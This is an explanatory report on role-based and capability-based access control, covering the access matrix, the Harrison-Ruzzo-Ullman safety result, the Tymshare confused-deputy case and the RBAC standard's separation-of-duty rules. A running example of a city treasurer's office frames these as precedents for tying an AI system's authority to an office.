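# Role-based and capability-based access control as precedents for authority tied to an office

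## Background: offices, permissions and who decides

Access control is the part of computer security that determines which people and programs may do what to which files, records and machines. It became a field of study in the 1960s, when many users began to share one computer. According to Lampson's *Protection* (1971), the original motive was to keep one user's malice or error from harming the others.

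Organisations brought a further need, because much of what they want to protect belongs to offices. An office is a position with defined powers and duties that outlasts the people who occupy it, and the officeholder is its current occupant. A computer system that acts for an office must be able to tell which requests count as the office's. This partly means keeping up with changes in personnel. When a treasurer retires on Friday, the system should reject her requests on Monday, accept her successor's, and still have the budget files. It is harder to distinguish official requests from private ones made by the same person. A treasurer who orders a payment to one of the city's suppliers acts for the city, but she does not if she orders a payment to the builder who is redoing her kitchen, even though she is the current officeholder and has used the correct password.

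Several writers have recently proposed that an AI system inside an institution should answer to the office it serves, not to the person who currently holds that office. On this view, an AI assistant in a treasurer's department would follow instructions that fall within the treasurer's powers, keep working when a new treasurer takes over, and refuse orders that the treasurer gives for private ends.

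This report uses one invented example throughout. In a city treasurer's office, Adams is the treasurer, Baker is the clerk and Chen is the auditor. Baker prepares payment orders, Adams approves them, and Chen reads everything afterwards and writes a report. Later, Diaz replaces Adams as treasurer.

### How a computer decides a request

*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) sets out the model that most computer security uses. A principal requests an operation, such as reading or deleting, on an object, such as a file or a device. The principal may be a person, a program, a role or some combination of these. A checker called the reference monitor examines each request and grants or refuses it.

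The checker needs trustworthy information about where a request came from and what rule governs the object. Authentication establishes who made the request, and authorization interprets the rule to determine who is trusted to access the object. A system can get either one right and the other wrong. If a thief types Adams's password, the checker applies the correct rule to the wrong person. If Adams left last month and nobody has updated the rules, the checker identifies her correctly but still lets her approve payments.

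The first question has a neat solution inside a single machine. Lampson described an idealised system in which programs communicate only by messages, and the system adds the sender's number to the start of each message. If program 6389 sends the numbers 31, 45 and 9, the receiver gets 6389, 31, 45 and 9. The sender cannot alter the first number. The number doesn't need to be secret, because knowing it doesn't help anyone impersonate program 6389. This is much harder across a network, since a request may pass through several machines that deserve different degrees of trust.

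Every request also has to go through the checker, including requests made during start-up, recovery and maintenance. This is one of eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a tutorial whose principles textbooks still repeat.

### The access matrix

For the rule itself, Lampson's paper supplied the picture that teachers of the subject still begin with. The access matrix is a table with a row for each principal and a column for each object. (Lampson's rows are "domains", meaning contexts that carry particular powers; a user on a shared computer is one example.) Each cell holds the set of operations that the principal in that row may perform on the object in that column. For the treasurer's office it might look like this:

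| | Ledger | Payment orders | Audit report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | read | read, approve | read |
| Baker | read, write | read, prepare | (nothing) |
| Chen | read | read | read, write |

Suppose Baker asks the system to approve a payment order while Adams is at lunch. The checker confirms that the request comes from Baker, looks in Baker's row under the column for payment orders, and finds "read" and "prepare" but not "approve", so it refuses the request. The same request from Adams would succeed.

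Each entry in a cell is a permission to perform one kind of operation on one kind of object. The table holds twelve permissions. A real city would have thousands of employees and millions of files, and nearly all the cells would be empty, so system designers almost never store the matrix as a grid. Instead, they divide it by row or by column.

Cutting by columns gives access lists. The list for payment orders reads: Adams, read and approve; Baker, read and prepare; Chen, read. It stays with the payment orders, and the checker consults it when a request arrives. Cutting by rows gives capability lists. Adams's row reads: ledger, read; payment orders, read and approve; audit report, read. Each item in it is a capability, an unforgeable reference that both names an object and gives its holder the right to use it. (Lampson's text at this point speaks of a domain's column. That is a slip, since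 the paper's own matrix has domains on the rows.)

Saltzer and Schroeder compared access lists and capabilities to everyday examples. A shop clerk who checks a list of credit customers is using an access list, and has to know who the customer is. A lock works like a capability system, because it opens for anybody who has the key. This difference matters for offices because a system with an access list identifies the person on whose account it acts. With capabilities, the link to an accountable person is looser, because the check doesn't depend on how the holder got the token.

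The two arrangements contain the same information but make different questions easy to answer, as *Access Control*, a 1990s survey by Sandhu and Samarati, explains. With access lists, an administrator can find out who can access the payment orders by reading one list, but must read every list in the system to find out everything Adams can access. With capability lists, the reverse is true.

When Diaz replaces Adams under access lists, someone has to change the name on each of the three objects, and a real city would have thousands. Administrators usually just delete the departing user's account, but Sandhu and Samarati pointed out that this fails when people move within the organisation instead of leaving it. If Adams now runs the parks department, she still needs an account. Under capabilities, Diaz only needs a copy of Adams's tokens, but taking back Adams's access is hard. She may have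 passed on copies without telling anyone, and Saltzer and Schroeder saw no way to find them all in a plain capability system without searching all of its storage. They reported a remedy from David Redell, in which a token points to an intermediate object, and whoever controls that object can destroy it to disable every copy that runs through it. The owner has to set this up beforehand.

Most working systems combine access lists with capabilities. When a user opens a file, the system checks the access list once and gives the user's program a temporary capability, which the program uses for every later read or write. This is much faster than checking the list each time. But if a user is removed from the list at noon, her program can still use a file it opened at eleven, unless the system also cancels the capabilities it has already issued. Saltzer and Schroeder therefore advised being suspicious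 of any scheme that gains speed by remembering the result of an earlier check.

### Who may change the table

Someone must have the right to put Diaz in and take Adams out, but the matrix does not show who. There are two broad answers. Under discretionary control, the owner of an object, typically whoever created it, decides who else may use it. Under mandatory control, a central authority decides and the owner cannot change the decision. These definitions follow *Assessment of Access Control Systems* (Hu, Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 2006), a report from the US standards institute NIST. Its example of mandatory control is military secrecy, where an officer who holds a Top Secret file cannot clear a colleague to read it or relabel it Secret.

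The two can also work together. A department head might let staff share their files as they please, as long as nobody outside the department gets access.

Lampson built discretionary control into the matrix. A principal with the entry "owner" in a cell may add any permission to any cell in the same column. If Adams owned the payment orders, she could write "approve" into Baker's cell before going on holiday. A copy flag on a single permission lets its holder pass that permission on. Lampson left open whether an owner should also be able to take away access, though most systems of the time allowed this.

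Ownership is a poor basis for deciding who can use an office's records. Sandhu and Samarati gave the example of a bank account, which has no owner in the relevant sense because the customer who opens it should not decide which bank staff can access it. Officials get access because of their jobs. The same is true of the city's ledger. Adams may have created the file, but only because she happened to be the one at the keyboard, and it would be odd for her to keep control of it after moving to the parks department.

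Saltzer and Schroeder had described a similar problem. A member of a company's finance department falls ill, and a co-worker needs the budget file. If only the absent employee can change the file's access list, the manager cannot give the co-worker access unless the employee arranged for this beforehand. One solution is to put the lists in a hierarchy, so that each list has a higher one that determines who may change it. The department's administrator can then change the file's list, and if the administrator is unavailable, someone higher up can.

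That solves the problem of the absent officeholder but makes the administrator very powerful. Saltzer and Schroeder objected to leaving that power unchecked, because higher authority outside computers rarely is: a police officer needs a warrant to search a house, and in some firms a manager who wants to open an employee's locked cabinet must get the key from the security office, which records it in a logbook. They described a similar check for computers, a field in the access list called the prescript, which would trigger a safeguard whenever anyone tried to change the list. The system might record who made the change, delay it for a day, wait until a second person asked for the same change, or wait for a signal from a designated third party. In the treasurer's office, the computer staff could enter Diaz as treasurer, but the entry might take effect only when the city clerk confirmed the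 appointment. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that designers in 1975 had not developed the idea very far.

A user who can change the table may be able to do more than the table lists. Baker's row contains no permission to approve payments, but if Baker may edit the access list for payment orders, Baker can add the permission and then use it. A principal's permissions are the entries in the system's rules, while its authority is everything it can bring about, directly or by getting others to act, and can be far larger. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that to learn whether a user could ever reach a file, one must ask whether the user has access, then whether the user may change who has access, then whether the user may change who may change it, and so on. Hu and colleagues add that this kind of question is undecidable in general, which means that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every possible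 set of rules. Designers can build in constraints that keep permissions from leaking, but these constraints also limit what the rules can allow.

The main weakness of the matrix as an account of authority is that it offers no method for working out where a long series of changes could lead. *Thinking About Capabilities* (Shapiro, 2004), a talk on the capability-based operating system EROS, pointedly omits Lampson's paper from its list of useful formal models because a static snapshot reveals little about how a changing system will develop. That is a bit hard on Lampson, whose paper does include rules for changing the cells, but those rules cover only one change at a time.

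### Principals that are not persons

Another gap in the table for the treasurer's office is that it has a row for Adams but none for the treasurer. The model doesn't require this, because a principal is whatever the system holds accountable for a request. Saltzer and Schroeder recognized that principals need not match individuals one to one. They gave the example of a database that only a whole committee may change, which calls for a principal that no single member can use alone. They also described the protection group, a principal that several people may use. The system keeps a list of the group's members, and the access lists name the group.

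With a group called "treasurer", Diaz's arrival requires one change to the membership list, and the thousands of access lists stay as they are. The formal rules for roles that researchers developed from the early 1990s onward build on much the same idea. Lampson, Abadi and colleagues also included the authority of a job position, which different people may hold at different times, among the things others can speak for. But checking group membership does not check the purpose of a request. Once Diaz is a member, a request to pay the city's supplier and a request to pay Diaz's own builder reach the checker under the same name and get the same answer.

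### Least privilege and three failures

Saltzer and Schroeder's best-known principle, least privilege, requires every program and user to operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." This limits the damage from an accident or error and reduces the number of programs that investigators must examine when someone misuses a permission. According to *Security Design Principles* (2012), their list of principles grew out of five that Saltzer drew from Multics, an early multi-user system, in a 1974 article.

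The principle applies within one person's working day as well as between people. Saltzer and Schroeder suggested that a user responsible for valuable records sign in as a different principal, one without access to those records, when using the computer for something unrelated. Adams does not need the power to approve payments when she answers routine letters. If she signs in without that power, a faulty program she starts while writing them cannot use it.

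Systems that tie authority to a position tend to go wrong in three ways. Role assumption fails when someone other than the rightful holder takes on the position's permissions, as a thief does with Diaz's password. Privilege creep is the build-up of permissions that people or programs no longer need. For example, Adams can still read the ledger two years into the parks job. A confused deputy is a program that has authority from two sources and is led to use one source's authority to carry out the other's request. For example, Chen, who may only read the ledger, tells a printing program to save a printout there, and the program overwrites the ledger because it has its own right to write to it.

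## 1966 to 1988: capabilities and the confused deputy

In 1966, five years before Lampson published the access matrix, Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT worked out how a computer could store permissions by row. They described a supervisor, the core of an operating system, for a computer that runs many users' programs at once. The design was hypothetical but influenced many later machines. *Early Capability Architectures*, a chapter on those machines, credits Dennis and Van Horn with introducing the word "capability".

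### The design of 1966

A capability in this design contains a pointer to one object, the operations it allows, and a bit that shows whether the holder owns the object. For a stretch of memory, the operations are combinations of reading, writing and executing. The pointer is a unique number that the supervisor assigns when it creates the object, not a memory address, so the supervisor can move the object without affecting the capabilities that refer to it.

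Each running program has a list of capabilities and can use only the objects they point to. It refers to each capability by its position on the list. If the payment orders are item 2 on the list of a program Baker is running, the program reads them by sending the supervisor a request to read item 2. The supervisor looks up the item, confirms that it allows reading, and follows its pointer to the orders.

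This is also why a program cannot forge a capability. The program only handles the number 2, and if it sends a different number, it gets another item from its own list or an error. The protection depends on keeping the list out of the program's reach, which early machines did in different ways. MIT's first working version, on a small PDP-1 computer, kept the list in memory that only the operating system could read or change. The Chicago Magic Number Machine, which a university group began in 1967 and never finished, had separate registers and memory segments for capabilities and for ordinary data. A program could copy a capability from one place to another but could not do arithmetic on it or overwrite part of it. The designers never gave users ordinary data access to a capability segment, since a user who had it could write a new capability there.

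In Dennis and Van Horn's design, a program could start a subordinate program with an empty capability list and copy items from its own list into the new one, choosing which operations each copy allowed. Suppose Adams wants to test a program that adds up payment orders. She starts it with a single capability, which only lets it read the orders. If the program is faulty, it cannot approve a payment or damage the ledger. Passing on a weaker form of an authority is called attenuation. Users could also store capabilities in a directory under text names and mark each entry as private or free for others to fetch.

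A protected procedure is a program that runs with its own list of capabilities instead of its caller's, plus one capability that the caller passes to it for that call. The caller can't access the procedure's files, and the procedure can't access the caller's, except for the object that the caller passed. A billing routine, for example, could keep its records private while serving anyone who called it.

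### Can an owner tell where a right will end up?

Once users can pass rights on, an owner who is about to share something will want to know who could eventually get it. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, gave this question an exact form. Their model consists of an access matrix, a fixed set of rights and a fixed set of commands. Each command checks whether certain cells contain certain rights. If they do, it carries out a fixed series of steps, and each step either enters or deletes a right in one cell, or creates or destroys a row or column. For example, the command that lets an owner share a file for reading is:

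> If "own" is in the cell (owner, file), enter "read" into the cell (friend, file).

A command leaks a right if it enters that right into a cell that did not already contain it. A starting matrix is safe for a right if no sequence of commands can leak it. Leaks are not always bad, because any system that allows sharing has them. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggested removing trusted people from the matrix before checking whether it is safe. Suppose Adams is considering letting Baker approve payments while she is on holiday. She adds "approve" to Baker's cell, removes her own row, and checks whether any sequence of commands could then put "approve" in any other cell.

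Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this question correctly for every matrix and every set of commands. Their proof uses Turing machines, which are mathematical models of a computer. Each has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite number of internal states. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can determine, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever reach its final state. Harrison and colleagues showed that an access matrix can imitate any Turing machine.

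Each cell of the tape becomes a principal in the matrix, with a row and a column. Each principal owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the principal has over itself, and so does the machine's current state, which sits with the cell under the head. If the tape contains W, X, Y and Z, and the machine is in state *q* with its head on the second cell, the matrix is:

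| | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | W | own | | |
| s2 | | X, *q* | own | |
| s3 | | | Y | own |
| s4 | | | | Z, end |

If a Turing machine reading X in state *q* writes Y, changes to state *p* and moves left, the matching command checks that s1 owns s2 and that s2 has the rights X and *q* over itself. It then deletes those two rights, enters Y in their place, and gives s1 the right *p* over itself. If the head moves right past the last cell, another command creates a new principal. The right that stands for the final state appears in the matrix exactly when the machine reaches that state, so an algorithm that could always determine whether a right could leak would also solve the halting problem, which had been proved unsolvable.

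Harrison and colleagues also described a single set of commands for which no algorithm can give the right answer for every starting matrix. This rules out finding a separate algorithm for each system.

The question has an answer in some restricted cases, such as when each command performs only a single step. A command then cannot both create an object and put rights on it, so creating many objects gives an attacker no advantage over creating one. Harrison and colleagues used this to show that at most *g*(*s* + 1)(*o* + 1) + 1 commands need to come before a leak, where *g* is the number of rights, *s* the number of principals and *o* the number of objects (counting principals as objects). The treasurer's office has four rights, three principals and six objects, so the limit is 113 commands. A program can therefore search for leaks and stop at that limit. But they admitted that such systems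 are not very realistic. Even the ordinary rule that whoever creates a file owns it takes two steps.

The question can also be answered if no command can create anything. The same is true in principle of any real computer, because its storage is finite, but working out the answer can take impractically long. Also in 1976, according to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system in which the time needed to check safety grows only in proportion to the system's size.

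The proof for single-step commands contained a mistake that several textbooks repeated. Harrison and colleagues assumed that deleting a right never helps cause a leak, but Tripunitara and Li (2013), in *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found a counterexample. If a user has a right, loses it and gets it back, the last step counts as a leak under the 1976 definition, although the user ends up with nothing new. They repaired the proof and argued for a better definition, under which a system is unsafe only if a right can appear somewhere it was missing at the start. The original argument is correct under this definition, but the general question is undecidable under both.

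Harrison and colleagues warned that their theorem doesn't show that any particular system is unsafe or that it can't be proved safe. The theorem does mean that no single program can audit every set of rules the city might adopt for an office, but the city can choose rules simple enough for a program to audit.

### The compiler at Tymshare

Nobody's permissions changed in the failure that gave the confused deputy its name, so it involved no leak of this kind. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes the failure, which happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The operating system protected files much as Unix does.

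Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, as the file (SYSX)FORT in a directory called SYSX. A customer who ran it could name a file to receive optional debugging output. Hardy's team changed the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file called (SYSX)STAT. Customers running the compiler had no right to write to that file, so the team gave the compiler a "home files license", which let a program write to any file in its own directory.

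The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called (SYSX)BILL. A customer learned this name and gave it to the compiler as the place to put the debugging output. The compiler requested permission from the operating system to write to that file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had a licence for SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

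It's hard to blame any line of the compiler. The code that wrote the debugging output worked as intended when it wrote to the file the customer named. The compiler could have rejected file names in other people's directories, but customers had good reasons to send output to another directory. It could have rejected names in SYSX, but the programmers wrote this code before the name SYSX existed, and some people had a legitimate right to put output there. Rejecting only (SYSX)BILL would have left the other sensitive files in SYSX exposed, and someone would have had to revise the compiler whenever a new file was added.

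Hardy concluded that the code had been correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when his team added the licence. To notice this in time, they would have had to check every place where the compiler wrote to a file. Even then, it was not clear what they should have changed.

Changing the operating system's rules for opening files worked no better. Whenever the developers added a clause to allow a new category of access, they created security holes in programs that had been secure, and whenever they added a restriction, they broke programs that legitimately needed the access. The last time Hardy wrote the rule out in full, it contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

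The developers then added a system call that let a program "switch hats", or choose which of its two authorities to use for a request. This fixed the original problem. The compiler could open the debugging file under the customer's authority, and if the customer named the billing file, the request would fail. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities. The system also had kinds of authority unrelated to files, and the developers saw no obvious way to extend the call to cover them. The changes ended up scattered across the system.

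### Two sources of authority

Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. The customer lent it his authority by running it, and the licence gave it authority over SYSX. The programmers meant it to use the licence for the statistics and the customer's authority for the debugging output, but the compiler could not specify which authority to use for each request. Hardy called it a "confused deputy" because it acted for two parties and mixed up their authority.

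An ordinary access-list check makes this confusion easy. In the lecture slides *Object Capabilities*, Heiser (2025) writes the check as a short function that takes the user making the request, the kind of access, and the object's access list. It has no input for the party on whose behalf the program is acting.

Hardy also pointed out that the system used one mechanism to tell the compiler which file to write to and another to authorise the writing. The customer supplied the file's name, which anyone can type, and the licence supplied the right to write to it. The operating system combined the two although they came from different parties. In the same way, the treasurer's printing program overwrites the ledger even though Chen supplies only its name.

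### The capability solution

In a capability system, the people who install the compiler give it a capability to write to STAT, so it needs no licence for the rest of SYSX. A customer who wants debugging output gives the compiler a capability for the file that should receive it. The compiler uses the first capability to write statistics and the second to write debugging output. Since a capability already identifies its file, the compiler never handles a file name. The protected procedure of 1966 worked the same way, with its own capability list and one capability from its caller.

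A customer can no longer overwrite BILL, because he has no capability for it to pass to the compiler. He can't overwrite STAT either. The compiler holds a capability for that file, but the customer can't tell it to use that one for debugging output. An administrator who has a capability for a file in SYSX can pass it to the compiler and get output there, which a ban on the name SYSX would have prevented. The compiler needs no change when someone adds a file to the directory.

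People would still want to type file names. KeyKOS, the operating system that Hardy and his colleagues later built, had directories, but programs reached them through capabilities. A name that a customer types can then refer only to files reachable through the customer's own directories.

Hardy also reported that his team's capability systems were usually smaller than comparable systems with access lists, because capabilities replaced many special-purpose mechanisms. The team had feared that capabilities would take up most of the computer's storage. Hardy gave no measurements, and he was not a neutral judge, because he was a senior architect at Key Logic, which worked on KeyKOS.

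### How good is the argument?

All of this rests on one story, which Hardy called "nearly true" because he had changed details he considered inessential. We can't tell from it how often such accidents happened, though later cases involving browsers, phones, cloud services and AI agents suggest that the problem was not unique to Tymshare. But the argument doesn't depend on frequency, because anyone can follow the steps and confirm that a system with these rules permits this outcome.

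The compiler contained no malicious code, and the accident didn't need a malicious customer. Hardy wrote only that some user "came to know the name", although he later called the event a crime. Retellings tend to add an attacker. The Purdue lecture slides *Capability-Based Systems* describe "a malicious user", and a set of University of Texas slides that shares the title *The Confused Deputy* labels the customer's request an attack. This makes the lesson narrower than it was. A customer who typed the wrong name by mistake would have destroyed the same records, so screening programs for hidden code and customers for bad intentions would not have prevented the loss. (When a program does contain hidden code that abuses the authority of the person running it, the usual name is a Trojan horse. Hardy regarded this as a companion problem.)

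The most obvious defence of access lists, that the compiler's licence was far too broad, addresses only part of the problem. The compiler needed to write to one file but could write to a whole directory, which violates the principle of least privilege. If Tymshare had put the compiler on the access list for STAT and nothing else in SYSX, the billing records would have survived. But the customer could still have named STAT as the debugging file, and the compiler would have overwritten its own statistics. Hardy anticipated this when he reminded readers that any solution had to protect STAT as well.

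The defender can also point out that switching hats worked. Hardy complained that the method was complicated and hard to extend, but he was describing one company's operating system, and a cleaner design might do better. The programmer would still have to choose the right authority before every request. A programmer who forgets may not notice, because the program works normally until someone supplies the wrong name. A programmer in a capability system can also make mistakes, such as writing debugging output to the statistics file, but that bug would appear on the first test, whatever name the customer typed.

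Another reply is to open the file before the compiler starts. In the University of Texas version, a small launcher program opens the debugging file and passes the compiler a file descriptor, the temporary capability that the system issues when it opens a file. If the launcher has only the customer's authority, the access list for the billing file stops the launcher from opening it. This solves the problem on an ordinary system with access lists, and it is probably the defender's best answer. However, the defender then uses access lists only to decide who may open a file, and has adopted capabilities for handing the file to a deputy.

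Hardy argued that capabilities must be the foundation of the whole system, and that some systems that added them to older mechanisms had the disadvantages of both. The Tymshare case shows only that a deputy should receive an object and the right to use it together, which a mixed system can arrange.

The protection also has limits within a pure capability system. *On Access Control, Capabilities, Their Equivalence, and Confused Deputy Attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) gave the first formal definition of a program free of such attacks, and proved that capabilities cannot prevent all of them. *Confused deputy*, a discussion thread among people who work with capabilities, suggests why. A deputy is not vulnerable if it uses capabilities for everything it has to identify, but many normal programs don't meet this severe restriction.

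The treasurer's office could easily break the restriction. Suppose its payment program holds a capability for the whole ledger, and Baker chooses which account to charge by typing its number. Baker may charge only the road repair account, but types the number for payroll. The number is just a name, like (SYSX)BILL, and the program uses its own authority to charge payroll. To prevent this with capabilities, the city would need a separate capability for each account, and Baker would have to give the program the one for road repairs instead of typing a number.

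## 1987 to 2004: permissions attached to roles

The payment program that lets Baker charge the payroll account is authorized to write to the ledger, so checking who may read or write each file would not reveal that anything is wrong. Clark and Wilson (1987) addressed problems of this kind in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, when most discussion of computer security was about keeping secrets and the US Department of Defense had written the security criteria. They argued that businesses worry more about integrity, meaning that records are correct and change only in proper ways. Much of a city's ledger is public, but a false entry can cost the city money.

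Clark and Wilson's policy has two main parts. The first is the well-formed transaction, a program that changes records only in ways that keep them consistent with one another. A program that pays a supplier, for example, would lower an account balance and add a line to the payment log in the same operation. The second is separation of duty, a rule that no one person may carry out all the steps of a sensitive task. This rule keeps the records consistent with the outside world, which a computer cannot verify by itself. It cannot check, for example, whether a load of gravel has reached the depot. The University of Cambridge's *Commercial Security* explains that Clark and Wilson treated business records as a model of the enterprise, which people can check by counting the actual stock and money.

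*On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, by Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, repeats Clark and Wilson's example of a purchase. It has four steps: ordering the goods, recording the invoice and comparing it with the order, checking that the goods have arrived and match the invoice, and authorising the payment. A person who did all four could invent an order and a delivery and then pay a friend. Requiring a different person for each step would prevent this, but an organisation might settle for three people, as long as whoever orders the goods never authorises the payment.

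### The rules of 1992

Clark and Wilson's scheme enforced separation user by user. Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992), who worked at NIST, proposed in *Role-Based Access Controls* to enforce it through roles. They objected to the common view that discretionary control suits companies and civilian agencies, because in many of these organisations, as in Sandhu and Samarati's bank, the information doesn't belong to the people who work with it. A hospital can let a doctor prescribe medicine without letting her pass that power to a nurse. Under role-based access control, users cannot pass on permissions at their own discretion. Adams can't let Baker approve payments while she is on holiday, or hand over a copy of a token.

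Ferraiolo and Kuhn defined a role as a set of transactions that its members can perform. A transaction is a program together with the data it uses. They chose transactions over plain reading and writing because people in different roles may need the same access to the same files. For example, a bank teller who records a deposit and a supervisor who corrects one may both need to read and write the same files, and differ only in the program they run and in what it writes to the log.

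The formal version uses three sets for a subject *s*, which is a user active in the system, and a role *r*:

- AR(*s*) is the active role of *s*, the one *s* is using now.
- RA(*s*) is the set of roles that *s* may take on.
- TA(*r*) is the set of transactions that members of *r* may perform.

If exec(*s*, *t*) means that *s* can execute transaction *t* at this moment, the rules are:

1. **exec(*s*, *t*) ⇒ AR(*s*) ≠ ∅.** A subject can execute a transaction only if it has an active role.
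2. **AR(*s*) ⊆ RA(*s*).** A subject's active role must be one that it may take on.
3. **exec(*s*, *t*) ⇒ *t* ∈ TA(AR(*s*)).** A subject can execute a transaction only if its active role includes that transaction.

Suppose Adams retires and the administrator removes "treasurer" from RA(Adams), leaving it empty. By rule 2, AR(Adams) must also be empty, so by rule 1 Adams can't execute any transaction, however many the treasurer's role includes. If she moves to the parks department instead, RA(Adams) contains only her new role, and she can keep her account without her old powers.

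The arrows in rules 1 and 3 point only one way, so a role permits a transaction without guaranteeing it. Ferraiolo and Kuhn note that a system can add further restrictions, such as letting a trainee hold the role of supervisor but use only some of its transactions. Diaz is the treasurer, and approving payments is part of that role. The three rules do not stop her from approving a payment to her own builder, but the city could add a check that does.

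Ferraiolo and Kuhn also described an optional fourth rule, for systems in which a transaction is only a program and does not include fixed data. Under this rule, the system checks whether a role may use a given program on a given object in a given way. This would block Baker's payroll trick, because the system would check whether a clerk may charge the payroll account through the payment program, not just whether the program can write to the ledger. If different clerks may charge different accounts, the city needs a separate role for each group of clerks. Ferraiolo and Kuhn thought the check useful in some applications but expected it to add significant overhead for a limited gain in integrity.

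### Users, roles, permissions and sessions

The basic idea of roles dates from the multi-user systems of the early 1970s, but software makers disagreed about what a role system should include. In 1996 Ravi Sandhu and three colleagues published a family of models, now known as RBAC96, that starts with a simple version and adds features. *Role-based Access Control* (Sandhu, 1998) gives the details.

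The base model has a set of users *U*, a set of roles *R*, a set of permissions *P* and a set of sessions *S*. Two relations link them:

- UA ⊆ *U* × *R* records which users hold which roles.
- PA ⊆ *P* × *R* records which permissions belong to which roles.

A session is a period of activity in which a user has activated some or all of her roles. Each session has exactly one user, and its roles must be among those that UA gives that user. The session has all the permissions that PA attaches to its active roles. Sandhu took users to be human beings for simplicity, but noted that the concept could extend to software agents and robots.

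Suppose the city has 40 clerks who need the same 25 permissions. If the administrator grants these directly, the system needs 40 × 25 = 1,000 entries. With a clerk role, it needs 40 entries in UA and 25 in PA, or 65 in total. When a clerk leaves, the administrator deletes one entry instead of 25. To give all the clerks a new permission, the administrator adds one entry instead of 40.

The treasurer's role has one member, so its 25 permissions take 26 entries, one more than direct grants would. As with a treasurer group, the role saves work when Diaz succeeds Adams, because the administrator makes two changes instead of 50. This works because a role's permissions tend to change slowly compared with its membership, as a NIST study of 28 organisations, cited by Sandhu, found.

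A role resembles the protection group of the 1970s, but Sandhu noted that most systems treat a group as a collection of users, while a role is a collection of both users and permissions. In Unix it is easy to list a group's members, but finding the group's permissions generally requires searching the whole file system. Under Sandhu's test, a role's permissions should be about as easy to find as its members, and only a few people should control either.

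The base model also lets a role exist without any members. Sandhu regarded a role as more stable than the particular people and permissions it brings together, which he considered transitory. Two roles with identical permissions are still separate roles. If Adams leaves on Friday and the city takes a month to choose Diaz, the treasurer's role stays in the system with its permissions attached, but nobody can use them.

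This is close to an office, though an office has duties as well as powers. Some researchers wanted roles to include duties, such as an obligation to submit a budget, but Sandhu left them out of all four RBAC96 models as too advanced. Permissions in these models can allow an action but not require one. The models also cannot easily require that somebody fill a post. An administrator can easily limit the treasurer's role to one member, but a minimum of one is harder to enforce because the system may not detect that the only member has disappeared and could do little about it anyway.

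Sessions apply Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to sign in without unneeded powers. Diaz can answer letters in a session with only a general staff role switched on. She doesn't need a second account, which would make her actions harder to trace and undermine any rule limiting the roles one person can hold. But the base model leaves the choice of roles to the user, so sessions protect only people who switch off the roles they don't need. Sandhu also wanted the system to verify that a request to change roles comes from the user and not from a program acting for her, since a faulty program could otherwise switch on the treasurer's role.

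A session stays tied to one user until it ends, but shift workers sometimes hand over a running session without logging out, to avoid interrupting the work. If Adams did this on her last day, the system would record Diaz's first approvals under Adams's name. Sandhu blamed the design of existing systems and thought a well-designed one could let the work continue from one person's session to the next.

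### Role hierarchies and the standard

RBAC96 also allows hierarchies, in which senior roles inherit the permissions of junior ones. In Sandhu's medical example, a physician can do everything a health-care provider can, and a specialist can do everything a physician can. The hierarchy is a partial order, meaning that every role inherits from itself, inheritance carries through intermediate roles, and two different roles can't inherit from each other.

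An organisation chart can be a poor guide to such a hierarchy, because a boss doesn't always need the permissions of the people she manages. Sandhu described test engineers who want to keep unfinished work from their project supervisor. His solution was to split their role in two, so that the supervisor inherits the permissions of one part but not those of the other, a private role.

*Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) combined these ideas into a draft. The American National Standards Institute approved the final version, *Role Based Access Control*, on 3 February 2004. It has four components: core, hierarchies, static separation of duty and dynamic separation of duty. Only the core, which includes sessions, is compulsory.

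The 2001 draft requires every system to list the members of a role and the roles of a user. Listing the permissions of a role is optional, because many well-accepted products couldn't do it. A product could therefore meet the core requirements without being able to show the city what its treasurer can do. Sandhu had made the ability to list a role's permissions one of his tests for whether a system has roles at all.

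### Separation of duty

Both kinds of separation in the standard use a set of roles *rs* and a number *n* of at least 2. The static kind limits the roles that a person may hold:

> For every user *u*, the number of roles in *rs* that *u* holds is less than *n*.

The dynamic kind limits the roles that a person may switch on together:

> For every session *s*, the number of roles in *rs* that are active in *s* is less than *n*.

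In the treasurer's office, clerks start payments and the treasurer approves them, so *rs* = {clerk, treasurer} and *n* = 2. Under the static rule, if Baker is a clerk, the system blocks an administrator from also making Baker treasurer, because Baker would then hold two roles in *rs*. Under the dynamic rule, Baker may hold both roles, perhaps to cover for Adams's holiday, but can't use both in one session.

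Ferraiolo and colleagues illustrate the dynamic rule with a shop cashier who is also a cashier supervisor. Supervisors approve corrections to an open cash drawer. To act as supervisor, the cashier has to drop the cashier role, which closes the drawer, so nobody can approve corrections to a drawer they are still using.

Payment orders do not close in this way. Baker can start a payment to a relative in a session as clerk, end that session, and approve the payment in a new session as treasurer. Neither session has two active roles from the set. Baker doesn't even have to end the first session, because the formula counts the roles in each session separately, although the draft's accompanying text mentions limits "within or across a user's sessions".

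Ferraiolo and Kuhn had meant something else by dynamic separation in 1992. Their version lets one person hold and use both roles, but nobody may authorise a payment that he or she started. To enforce it, the system must look at the user's identity as well as the role, and remember who started each payment. This is the rule that the treasurer's office needs. The three rules treat Baker's options as follows:

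| What Baker does | Static rule | Dynamic rule of the standard | 1992 rule on each payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds both roles | refused | allowed | allowed |
| Switches on both roles in one session | refused | refused | allowed |
| Starts a payment as clerk, then approves it as treasurer in another session | refused | allowed | refused |
| Starts a payment as clerk, gives up that role, becomes treasurer, then approves the payment | allowed | allowed | refused |

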